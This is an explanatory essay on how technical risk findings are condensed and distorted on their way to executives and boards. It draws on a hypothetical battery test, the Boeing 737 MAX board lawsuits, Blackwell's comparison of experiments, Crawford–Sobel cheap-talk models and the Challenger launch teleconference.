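# Communicating technical risk findings to nonexpert executives and boards

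## From technical findings to a decision

Organisations that run technical risks employ specialists to study them. Engineers test whether a rocket joint will hold, analysts estimate how much a bank's trades could lose, and evaluation teams at AI companies assess whether a new model could help someone do serious harm. But an executive, a committee or a board of directors decides whether to launch, trade or release. These decision-makers usually lack the training to check the specialists' work and nearly always lack the time, so they rely on a summary, which may be a memo, a slide, a colour rating or a single number. A decision can go wrong because the summary omits something important or the reader misunderstands it.

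### The reporting chain

The number of layers varies by company, but a finding commonly passes through five stages on its way up: measurement, an analyst's report, a manager's summary, an executive briefing and a board paper. In a hypothetical example, engineers at a home battery maker charge 60 batteries quickly at −10 °C, and two overheat.

The engineers who ran the tests know the most. They have the temperature curves and the ruined cells, and they know that both failures came from one supplier's batch. They also know that they ran out of time to test at −20 °C, a temperature some customers will encounter. They have spent six weeks on the work, and they write mainly for each other.

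An analyst then takes a week to write a 30-page report for the engineering department. The report leaves out most of the raw curves, along with the runs that the team repeated or gave up on, but keeps most of the doubts. Two failures in 60 is 3.3%, but the sample is small, so the analyst also gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, about 0.4% to 11.5%. A paragraph near the end mentions the missing test at −20 °C.

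The analyst's manager has an afternoon to turn this into one page for a vice-president who has six other products to watch. The manager cuts the range because it would take a paragraph to explain, and the missing test because it has no result to report. The page reads: "About 3% of units overheated in cold fast charging. Probable supplier fault, fix in progress." The manager could defend every word, but the 3% looks firmly established, and the supplier explanation looks like a diagnosis even though it began as a guess from two cells.

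Two weeks later the vice-president briefs the chief executive on launch readiness. They have half an hour for 14 items, and the battery gets one line, marked yellow. The chief executive can still ask questions, but nobody who ran the test is in the room. In the board paper, the line becomes "supplier quality under active management" and appears in an appendix.

Directors have little time to stop at such a line. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), guidance for the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, reports that the average board pack was 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019, and that directors spend around four hours reading it. Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* gives a reading speed of up to 30 pages an hour, so four hours cover at most 120 pages, a little over half the pack. Other sources give higher page counts. Governance Intelligence's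 *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) reports that directors receive between 300 and more than 500 pages across board and committee meetings in a short period. *Information overload* (2019), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that packs in financial services often exceed a thousand pages.

Some of these figures deserve caution. Board Intelligence, which also co-produced the Pantelides guidance, sells advice on board papers, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. The four-hour figure is anecdotal. Still, directors at half the organisations in the survey that Governance Intelligence covered had told their organisations that the papers were too long.

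A board paper typically has a staff author, an executive sponsor who answers for its content, and a company secretary who assembles the board pack. Sometimes none of them checks it properly. One company secretary told Pantelides that executive sponsors were responsible for checking papers but generally had no time to do it. Only 56% of organisations give managers a clear, detailed brief on what the board wants to know. Without one, an author who has never sat in a boardroom has to guess.

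Pantelides recommends a summary of no more than one page, built around three to five questions with the answers up front, in plain language and without operational detail that the board does not need. He also recommends telling the board how confident the author is and why. These recommendations are in tension. Most of a 220-page pack would probably be better shorter, and 60% of organisations say their papers are too operational. But a serious technical risk can look operational until quite late. For example, a conscientious author following the advice would leave out two hot batteries from one supplier's batch.

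AI has begun to condense findings further. Authors use it to draft the one-page summary, and directors use it to summarise the papers they receive. In a survey that Governance Intelligence covered, 10% of organisations use AI tools to prepare, compile or distribute board materials or to document meetings. That figure is probably low, because Pantelides describes unacknowledged use as already widespread.

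### What executives decide and what boards oversee

Executives run the company. They approve design changes, set production rates and choose launch dates, and they can usually halt a launch without asking anyone. The board oversees them. It approves strategy and major spending, reviews management's performance, and seeks assurance that the company is managing its risks. Most board members are non-executive directors, outsiders who serve part-time. According to Board Intelligence, they spend between 1.5 and 3.5 days a month on each board. Some boards make launch or release decisions themselves, but more often the executives decide and then tell the board.

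Neither executives nor directors can redo the analysis. A chief executive with a free week and the right degree could perhaps work through the battery report, but the battery is one of dozens of items, and the staff whose work is in question hold the data. Directors have even less to go on, because nearly everything they read about the company comes from its management. Appointing engineers to the board helps because they know which questions to ask, but they still rely on reports about the bolts rather than inspecting the bolts themselves.

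A board can make sure that serious findings have a way to reach it. In Delaware, whose corporate law governs Boeing, this is a legal duty. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and then monitor it. They breach the duty if they never set one up, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

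Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, and Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, had to decide whether the case could proceed.

The complaint said Boeing had no regular way for safety findings to reach its board. From 2011 until August 2019 the board had five standing committees, for audit, finance, compensation, special programmes and governance, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. Several airlines had board safety committees at the time. A former director had said that Boeing's board lacked "any tools to oversee" safety. Boeing had given the shareholders more than 630,000 pages of internal records before the suit, and Judge Zurn thought it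 reasonable to infer that if those records contained no evidence in the directors' favour on a point, no such evidence existed. The judge let the claim against the directors proceed on both alleged grounds, that they had failed to establish a reporting system for safety and that they had knowingly ignored a warning.

This was a ruling on allegations, which a judge at that stage takes as true. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the court had only a partial record and said they were confident about what the full one would show. No trial tested that, because the parties settled for $237.5 million and reforms that included a board committee for aerospace safety and at least three directors with relevant expertise.

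Then, in January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, and this time the same judge dismissed the case. Zurn (2026) recounted in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that by then the board discussed safety at every meeting. The new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years and received four kinds of report, including one meant to notify it of serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable. The shareholders listed warnings from these reports over 95 pages of their complaint. Zurn answered that the warnings concerned general risks, that managers were visibly working on them, and that the law "does not demand omniscience". Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, of the law firm that defended Boeing, noted that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot bring the same claim again.

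The reporting system had still missed the door plug. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back. They had also made no record of the removal, so no report of it could reach a committee. The board's papers only just touched on the wider problem. Annual compliance reports to the directors noted that the Federal Aviation Administration had opened investigations and issued formal compliance notices. According to a later plea agreement, the regulator had issued numerous actions since 2019 about Boeing's policy on removals. Zurn held that the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the notices were about.

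That reasoning creates an awkward incentive, because a director who receives a vague report has less to answer for than one who receives a specific report and does nothing. The duty requires a working reporting channel and an honest effort to monitor it, but does little to ensure that the reports are any good.

### Four ways a finding can fail to change a decision

After an accident, people tend to say that "communication failed", which can mean several things. Suppose the battery company launches and a house burns down in a cold January.

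Perhaps the finding was **never sent** because the manager read the analyst's report, judged that the supplier would fix the problem, and left the finding out. On the eve of the Challenger launch, a NASA manager similarly chose not to pass on a contractor's concerns about cold weather. The missing bolts are another example, although in that case communication failed before anyone had a report to withhold.

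Perhaps someone sent the finding but **softened** it, so that "two of 60 batteries overheated and we have not tested at −20 °C" became "minor thermal anomalies, under evaluation". The writer may have meant to mislead, to sound measured, or to avoid a quarrel, and the reader cannot tell which. The Boeing records contain a possible example. Before a board call that followed the first crash, executives circulated talking points casting doubt on press accounts that blamed the software. The shareholders did not allege that anyone read the talking points out, so we cannot tell from the documents what the directors heard.

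A message can also be **unclear** even if no one softens it on its way to executives. The chief executive reads "3%" as three mild faults in a hundred, when the engineers meant three possible fires. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, heard from two managers who had been on the same call. One took it as advice to delay the launch, and the other took it as a list of questions to look into.

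Or the chief executive understood the finding and **overruled** it. The briefing covered the wide range and the missing test, the engineers recommended waiting, and the chief executive launched because a delay would have lost the winter season. That may have been a bad decision, even an indefensible one, but it was not a failure of communication, and a better slide would not have prevented it. A remedy would have to change who has the authority to launch, what they stand to gain, or how much proof of safety they must have first.

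Investigators often struggle to tell these apart because the difference lies in what the decision-maker believed at the time. Executives have a reason to remember that nobody told them about the risk, and engineers have a reason to remember that they were overruled. Real cases also mix the four, as when a manager softens a report because the last blunt one was overruled.

### Kinds of evidence

Accident inquiries provide the most detail. Investigators can compel testimony, collect drafts and compare two participants' memories of the same phone call. But they work backwards from the disaster, and a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of forty that week. They also seldom study launches where engineers raised similar worries and nothing went wrong, so an inquiry cannot show how often a given kind of summary misleads people. The Challenger commission thought it highly unlikely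 that the decision-makers would have launched had they known all the facts, a reasonable judgment that nobody can test. Investigations of bank failures have the same strengths and the same hindsight problem. Court rulings need one more caution, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assesses the complaint without deciding whether its allegations are true.

Bank supervisors can compare many firms at once and can read papers that outsiders never see. They mostly publish their findings without naming the firms, and they judge reports against a standard of good practice, so their findings don't show that better reports led to better decisions.

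Only experiments can isolate a cause with any confidence. Researchers randomly assign people to see either a colour-coded grid or the underlying numbers, then compare their choices. But the participants are rarely real directors. They are usually students or paid volunteers who spend ten minutes on an imaginary company, with no career at stake and no chief executive in the room, so the effect may be smaller or larger in a real boardroom.

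Surveys gather self-reports from real directors. In the data Pantelides reports, 49% of directors rate their papers good or excellent where authors get a clear brief, compared with 14% where they do not. Briefing may well help, but well-run companies probably also brief their authors and do most other things better. A satisfied director may still have misunderstood the paper. Researchers can detect such misunderstandings in interviews by asking people to explain a risk in their own words, but interviews cover few people and rely on memory.

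Theory explains why information should be lost between one layer and the next, which suggests where to look for the loss, but it doesn't measure the loss in any actual company. For AI developers, the evidence is mostly documents that the companies publish about their own procedures and models. These are often long and technical, but the company chooses what to include, and it rarely includes the briefing that its leaders read before deciding.

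## Why summaries lose information

In the battery example, the manager's one-page summary no longer mentioned the confidence interval or the missing test at −20 °C, though nobody had lied. Since the 1950s, statisticians, organisation theorists and economists have each explained losses like this. They make very different assumptions about the people involved, so a remedy based on one explanation may do nothing if another is correct.

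### What a summary is worth

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if a decision-maker with the result of the first can achieve any pattern of losses achievable with the result of the second, whatever the decision. An "experiment" here is any evidence that depends on the unknown truth, so an engineering report and a one-word summary of it both count.

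No summary is worth more to a rational decision-maker than the full result. *On Experiments* (2025) proves this in a few lines. A reader with the full result could write the same summary and base the same decision on it, so they can always do at least as well as a reader who has only the summary. The summary is worth as much as the full result only if it keeps every distinction that would change the decision.

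Suppose a company must decide whether to release a product. Holding it back gains nothing. Releasing it gains 1 unit of value, but serious harm would subtract 50. If the probability of harm is p, the expected gain from release is 1 − 50p, which is positive only when p is below 2%. Tests will estimate p at either 0.5% or 3.1%, which are equally likely, and the analyst reports both as "low".

An executive who knows that the analyst uses "low" for both 0.5% and 3.1% still cannot tell which result the analyst found. The two average 1.8%, which is under 2%, so the executive releases every time, for an expected gain of 0.10. With the actual figures, the executive would release at 0.5%, for an expected gain of 0.75, and hold back at 3.1%, avoiding an expected loss of 0.55. The expected gain would then average 0.375. Reporting only "low" is worth the same as no report, because without one the executive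 would also release based on the 1.8% average.

If the analyst instead writes "below 2%" or "above 2%", the expected gain goes back up to 0.375, although the summary is barely longer. As *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, the amount of information preserved matters less than how much of it is relevant to the decision. Ten pages on test conditions and sample sizes that ended in "low" would still give an expected gain of only 0.10, unless the reader could work out the result from those details.

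But this two-word summary works for only one decision. Suppose there is a third possible result, 1.5%, and all three are equally likely. After the analyst has written "below 2%", the board learns that serious harm would cost 100, so release is now worthwhile only if the risk is below 1%. If the board had the exact figure, it would release only at 0.5%, for an average gain of about 0.17. With the summary, it can't distinguish 0.5% from 1.5%, so it uses their average, 1%, and the expected gain from release is zero. If the cost had stayed at 50, the summary would have lost nothing.

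The converse of the theorem also holds. If one report is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, the second must be a "garbling" of the first, meaning that someone could produce it from the first by discarding detail or adding noise. Blackwell's 1951 proof covered cases with two possible states of the world, such as harm and no harm. Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended an equivalence that others had shown for finitely many outcomes. The resulting order is only partial (*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In many pairs of summaries, each is better for some decisions, so an author cannot write the best one-page version of a report without knowing what the board is deciding.

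Blackwell's theorem assumes an ideal reader. The executive in the example knows that the analyst calls both results "low", knows how likely each was, and averages them correctly. A real executive might take "low" to mean something like 0.5%, and would then expect to gain 0.75 from a release that is worth 0.10. The theorem also assumes that the reader has unlimited time, and it leaves out who writes the summary and what they want.

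### Who draws the conclusion

The analyst must know the threshold to write "below 2%". The 2% comes from the cost of 50, which is a judgment about how bad the harm would be, and the board would normally expect to make that judgment. If the analyst privately puts the cost at 30, the threshold rises to 3.3%, and the analyst writes "safe to release" at both 0.5% and 3.1%. The board reads this as a technical finding and cannot see the value judgment in it.

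In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) called the general process "uncertainty absorption". It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The battery manager did this by writing "probable supplier fault", and everyone higher up worked from that phrase.

A summary gives the manager who writes it power, whether or not the manager wants it. A vice-president cannot reconstruct the evidence from the summary, and so can only accept the conclusion, reject it or ask for more, which takes time. In practice, the vice-president judges the manager, considering whether they have been reliable before and whether they gain if the launch goes ahead. Meanwhile, other departments start acting on the conclusion. Purchasing complains to the supplier, marketing books the winter campaign, and reopening the question becomes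 more expensive each week.

In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson describes a related theory that a department gains influence by coping with uncertainty for others, being hard to replace, and being central to what others do. A risk team that turns raw test results into a verdict everyone is waiting for meets all three conditions. Such a team can still lose an argument to a chief executive who wants to launch, so its power is mostly over what the executive believes.

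People can also leave out doubts unintentionally. In experiments by Graeber and colleagues, people passing on forecasts by word of mouth lost information about a forecast's reliability more readily than its content, so reliable and unreliable forecasts had increasingly similar effects on listeners. The researchers traced this loss to limits on memory rather than a deliberate choice about what to pass on, and targeted reminders could overcome it. Forgetting is probably less of a problem for a manager condensing a written report, who can look back at the page, than for a vice-president who briefs the chief executive from memory two weeks later.

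*Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes experts who deliberately leave out their doubts because they feel that an explicit statement of uncertainty would look more precise than the evidence warrants. Decision-makers then have to guess how firm the evidence is.

The concept of uncertainty absorption describes how summaries lose information, but it cannot be used to calculate how much a reader loses or to predict whether a conclusion will be too cautious or too bold. Absorption is not always bad, since someone has to interpret data such as the temperature curves for the board.

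### Advice from someone with a stake

So far, the analyst and manager have been honest, though occasionally careless. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the reader's. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the reader cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

Suppose a product manager knows how ready the battery is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value was equally likely beforehand. The vice-president chooses the size of the winter launch on the same scale and wants it to match the battery's readiness. If readiness is t and the launch size is a, the vice-president's loss is (a − t)². The manager, whose bonus depends on sales, wants the launch to be 1/20 larger than the vice-president does, so the manager's loss is (a − t − 1/20)². Only the manager knows t, but both know everything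 else.

The manager and the vice-president cannot settle on exact reporting. If the vice-president believed exact figures, a manager with a battery at 0.40 would report 0.45 to get the preferred launch. The vice-president would learn to subtract 0.05, the manager would add a bit more, and the figures would no longer be informative.

Broad bands can remain credible because a manager can exaggerate only by a large amount. Suppose the manager can report only "low", "middle" or "high", and the vice-president responds to each by choosing the midpoint of its band. A manager whose finding falls exactly on the boundary between two bands must be indifferent between them, or managers with findings near the boundary would misreport. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) shows that this makes each band longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Here that difference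 is 0.2, so three bands that fill the scale have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47.

A manager whose battery is at 0.40 wants a launch of 0.45. Reporting "middle" gets 0.30 and reporting "high" gets 0.73, so the truthful report, "middle", gets the manager closer to 0.45. A fourth band is impossible at this bias, because the shortest of the four would need a length of −0.05. A scale with j bands can work only if the bias is less than 1/(2j(j − 1)), which is 1/4 for two bands, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the manager's reports carry no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that bands of this kind arise under much more general assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) later repaired errors in the proof without changing the theorem.

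So a company can end up with a three-level rating because the form has three boxes, or because the reader would not believe anything finer. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) draws a similar contrast between coarseness that comes from a limited number of signals and coarseness that comes from incentives. In the battery example, the bands themselves would differ:

| | Three boxes, shared interests | Manager wants a launch 1/20 larger |
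|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.13 |
| "Middle" | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| "High" | 0.67 to 1 | 0.47 to 1 |
| Vice-president's average squared error | 0.009 | 0.016 |

With no report, the error would be 0.083, so even a distrusted manager is well worth listening to. The company can add boxes if the form is too short, but if the problem is distrust, the vice-president would learn no more from ten boxes than from three. The distrusted manager's good news is also the least precise, because "high" covers more than half the scale, while "low", which the manager would rather not report, is fairly precise.

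The manager also loses from this. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models in the sender's position, gives a formula in which the sender's average loss equals the reader's plus the square of the bias. This manager's average loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the manager could report exactly and the vice-president believed the report. Before seeing the test results, a self-interested manager should therefore be willing to accept an independent check on their reports.

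People are somewhat more forthcoming than the model's managers. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found that senders in laboratory games conveyed less as their interests diverged from the receivers', as predicted, but consistently revealed more than the theory allows. The subjects were under fairly little pressure, though, because their careers didn't depend on a launch and they had no boss who might remember an unwelcome answer.

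The result also depends on the lack of proof. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, describes what happens if the sender can document the truth and cannot lie. The manager with the readiest battery shows the test results. The manager with the next best battery then has to do the same, because the vice-president will assume silence means something worse, and so on down the scale until everyone discloses. A second informed sender can also make honest reporting possible if the biases are small enough. Even without proof, a manager who cannot credibly say how ready two products are may still be able to credibly say which is readier.

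Communication can get worse without the sliding scale, which gave the two sides some common ground because both wanted a small launch for a battery that was not ready. If the only options are to launch or not, and the manager wants to launch regardless of the test results, then every manager will send whichever message gets the product launched, and the vice-president learns nothing. Sobel also points out that communication can fail even when interests are identical. If the vice-president ignores the reports, the manager has no reason to write them carefully, and if the manager writes them carelessly, the vice-president is right to ignore them.

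The size of the conflict may also change with circumstances. Jain and Roy consider a manager who gains from running a larger division and is keenest to expand when demand looks strong. In their main example, the manager could credibly make five distinctions after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. Good market news therefore makes internal reports less informative just when a company is most tempted to launch. Blackwell's theorem implies that more information never hurts a reader who decides alone. But it can hurt a reader who depends on an adviser with a stake in the decision, because the adviser may respond by saying less.

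Crawford and Sobel's model leaves out much that matters in a company. The manager knows readiness exactly, so there is no confidence interval to lose and no uncertainty to absorb. The vice-president knows exactly how biased the manager is, whereas real executives have to guess. The manager and vice-president also have all the time they need to work out what a message means.

### When the full report fails too

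Directors have time to read only a little over half of an average board pack, so sending them the full findings instead of a summary can also lose information. Suppose the pack contains the exact probability of harm from the release example, on a page chosen at random. The director has about a 55% chance of reaching it, and otherwise releases based on the 1.8% average. The expected gain is then 0.25, compared with 0.375 for a director who reads the full figures.

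Now suppose the director receives one line from an analyst, either "below 2%" or "above 2%", and the analyst is wrong one time in ten. The director always reads the line, and the expected gain is 0.31. This is better than the complete report unless the director has at least a 76% chance of finding the right page. The error rate and the random page are invented for the example, but a reader short of time can easily be better off with less information.

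Blackwell's theorem still holds when a director never reaches the page with the full result, because that director never has the result. But the theorem assumes that reading takes no time or effort, which is false in practice. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) makes a broader point, drawing on work by Herbert Simon, William Ocasio, Luis Garicano and Christopher Sims. Information that exists somewhere in an organisation may be unavailable, impossible to interpret or too much work to use when a decision is made. Economists who study "rational inattention", an approach associated with Sims, treat attention as a limited resource. In the release example, the exact figure is worth 0.275 more than the word "low". If finding and understanding the figure would mean neglecting other work worth more than that, the director is right not to look.

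Limited attention is a reason to keep a summary short, but it does not determine what the writer should cut. It also gives a writer with a stake in the decision a good excuse for omissions. A manager who failed to mention the missing test at −20 °C for lack of room and one who did so to protect the launch date would give the board the same page. A manager can also hide the problem in a long report by disclosing it on page 140, then later say truthfully that the board had the information. Sobel's argument for full disclosure depends on the reader noticing what the sender has left out, and a director with 14 items to cover may well not notice.

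If the board received the doubts in plain language on the first page, Blackwell's idealized reader would give them exactly the right weight, but researchers know much less about what actual institutions do. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), which reviews the question for systems built on language models, describes the evidence on institutional use as thinner than the evidence on individual users, which is itself incomplete. Even where audit records and validation documents include the uncertainty, the literature offers little guidance on how it should affect the conditions for deployment.

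## The Challenger launch teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, about 30 engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed by phone whether it was too cold to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The call ended with a recommendation to launch. The shuttle took off the next morning. Hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, causing the shuttle to break apart 73 seconds after liftoff and killing all seven people aboard.

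Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the secondary ring as a backup to the primary. Ignition bent the joint slightly open, so the primary ring had to move into position within about a sixth of a second, before the gap grew too wide. After earlier flights, engineers had sometimes found erosion, where hot gas burned a ring, or blow-by, where gas got past one. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the project.

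Nobody recorded the teleconference, so the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed it from the testimony of participants, who by then knew the shuttle had been destroyed and had reputations to protect.

### The recommendation not to launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings were at a calculated 53°F, and gas got past the primary ring in two of the joints between booster segments. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal engineer who inspected the recovered parts, testified that the grease between the rings was as black as coal.

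Thiokol's engineers had an afternoon to prepare their case. They faxed 13 or 14 charts, some typed and some handwritten, and the main call began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly reused one chart unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington. It stated his main worry about the joint but also gave the company's reasons for continuing to fly.

He argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, so the primary ring would seal more slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, the joint would open and the secondary ring might not seal either.

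Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back. Another participant pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the January 1985 flight had much more blow-by and darker soot. When he was asked again for data, he had only the charts to offer.

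Ground tests also counted against him. Four motors fired at 47°F to 52°F had shown no blow-by, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in Dunar and Waring's history of the Marshall center. Thiokol's engineers replied that crews had packed extra putty into the joints of those motors, which they could not do on a flight booster.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. This was the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight, and no calculation showed that the joint would fail at 52°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might not fly until April under it. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster,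 who ran Thiokol's booster programme, also declined to recommend a launch.

So at about 10:30 p.m. the answer was still no, and everyone on the line had understood it.

### The caucus

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the Utah group kept its phone on mute for about 30 minutes. Boisjoly showed his photographs of the soot again. His colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then made the decision among themselves. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody polled the engineers. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of facts that required a judgment call.

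The executives did have one argument that had not come across clearly on the call. In tests, an O-ring still sealed after technicians cut away 0.125 inches of it, about three times the worst erosion seen in January 1985.

Kilminster came back on the line and read out a case for launching from a handwritten notepad. Marshall asked for a copy, and he faxed a page about half an hour later. The Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes its wording. Kilminster conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary ring. He then cited the threefold margin, said that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not, and concluded that Challenger's boosters would not differ significantly from those of January 1985. The page also listed the O-rings as 20 degrees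 colder than on that flight, a figure he told the commission should have been 25.

The technical doubts were still on the page, so this was not a simple case of uncertainty absorption. But the page omitted that the engineers who had raised them still opposed the launch. No one at Marshall had heard the caucus, and when Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

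At least one Marshall engineer, Ben Powers, had told his boss that he fully supported the contractor and that it was too cold to launch. His boss did not tell Hardy, and Powers did not want to go over his boss's head.

### Who had to prove what

Nobody had fired a full-size booster with O-rings as cold as Challenger's would be, and there was little data to show whether the joint would hold or fail. The decision therefore depended on whether Thiokol had to show that the joint would hold, in which case the launch was off, or that it would fail, in which case the launch could go ahead.

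Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready. Lund testified that that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the reversal only days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that Thiokol could never have proved that the joints would fail, because five of them held during the launch.

Marshall's managers denied reversing anything. Mulloy said he had challenged the data as he would in any review, and others at Marshall remembered the questioning as ordinary. But Dunar and Waring quote notes in which a Marshall materials engineer asked whether anyone had ever expected to see Marshall want to fly when Thiokol did not. The fax also supports Lund, because it recommended launching even though it described the temperature data as "not conclusive". Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

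Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster director, was with the NASA managers in Florida and kept arguing during and after the caucus. He understood why they questioned 53°F, but not how they could accept anything below 40°F, which he believed was the motor's qualified limit. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine because such a huge mass of insulating propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours in −100°F air, so the booster could meet its temperature limit while the O-rings froze.

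A similar exchange took place the next morning over ice on the launch pad. An executive at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. One of them told the launch meeting that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, took this as a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, and noted that Rockwell had not asked him to stop. Ice did not cause the accident. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also that NASA had again seemed to want proof that a launch was unsafe.

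### What the launch officials heard

NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Contractors were at Level IV, project managers such as Mulloy at Level III, Aldrich at Level II, and Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at headquarters, at Level I. News of the dispute reached Level III but not Aldrich or Moore.

Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night. They told him that storms were driving away the booster recovery ships, so NASA might lose some parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the weather in the recovery area did not meet a written launch criterion, whereas no criterion covered the temperature of the joint. He considered the O-ring question a Level III matter that Level III had resolved.

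William Rogers, the commission's chairman, asked Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections. All four said no. The launch director added that if he had known, he would not have launched below 53°F.

Reinartz doubted that telling Aldrich would have changed anything, since Thiokol and Marshall by then agreed. The response of William Lucas, Marshall's director, suggests Reinartz may have been right. Lucas was outside the launch chain, but at 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told him that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it. He learned that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, and he saw the fax, but he did not object. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Aldrich would probably have needed to know that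 too, and a message that the matter was closed would not have included it.

### The flights missing from the charts

The managers on the call compared the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage. There were seven of these, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and they showed no obvious pattern. The managers did not compare them with the flights that had come back undamaged. The commission did so afterwards:

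| Calculated O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

All four cold-weather flights had damage, compared with three of the 20 warm-weather flights (15%). Comparing only the number of damaged flights, four and three, makes the two groups look similar.

If temperature made no difference, any four of the 24 flights were equally likely to be the coldest four. There are 10,626 ways to choose four flights from 24, and 35 ways to choose four from the seven with damage. Chance alone would therefore put damage on all four of the coldest flights about 0.3% of the time. The evidence is slightly weaker than this figure suggests, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data, which makes a striking split more likely to occur by luck. Excluding one warm flight, whose boosters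 sank before anyone could inspect them, raises the figure to 0.4%.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) fitted a smooth curve to the 23 flights with data instead of using the dividing line, and also found strong evidence that temperature mattered. They then estimated that a joint had at least a 13% chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F and about a 2% chance at 60°F. These estimates are less certain than the link between temperature and damage. No shuttle joint had yet failed catastrophically, so they had to assume how damage would lead to disaster, and 31°F was far colder than any flight in their data.

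### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that a better chart would have prevented the launch. He thought Thiokol's engineers had the right theory but failed to display the evidence for it. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) cite a count in which six of the engineers' 13 charts had no data on either temperature or O-ring damage, and six more had data on one or the other but did not relate the two. Tufte plotted every flight on a single scatterplot, which showed damage rising as temperature fell, and wrote that with such a chart "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

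Tufte also criticised the engineers for concentrating on blow-by, which had occurred on both the 53°F flight and the 75°F flight. Only the colder flight also had erosion, so in his view the warm flight would not have been a counterexample if the engineers had talked about erosion.

Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn his chart because they did not have the launch temperatures of all the flights, although they had tried to get them. The chart also mixes O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ widely. At the January 1985 launch, the air was at 64°F, but the O-rings were still at a calculated 53°F after a record cold spell. The engineers had deliberately concentrated on blow-by, in which gas passes a ring that has not sealed, because that was the failure they feared.

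Boisjoly co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a defence of his own work. It is convincing about what the engineers could do in one afternoon, but less convincing as a defence of the two organisations, which had a year after the January 1985 flight to assemble 24 temperatures. The commission found that neither had done such an analysis.

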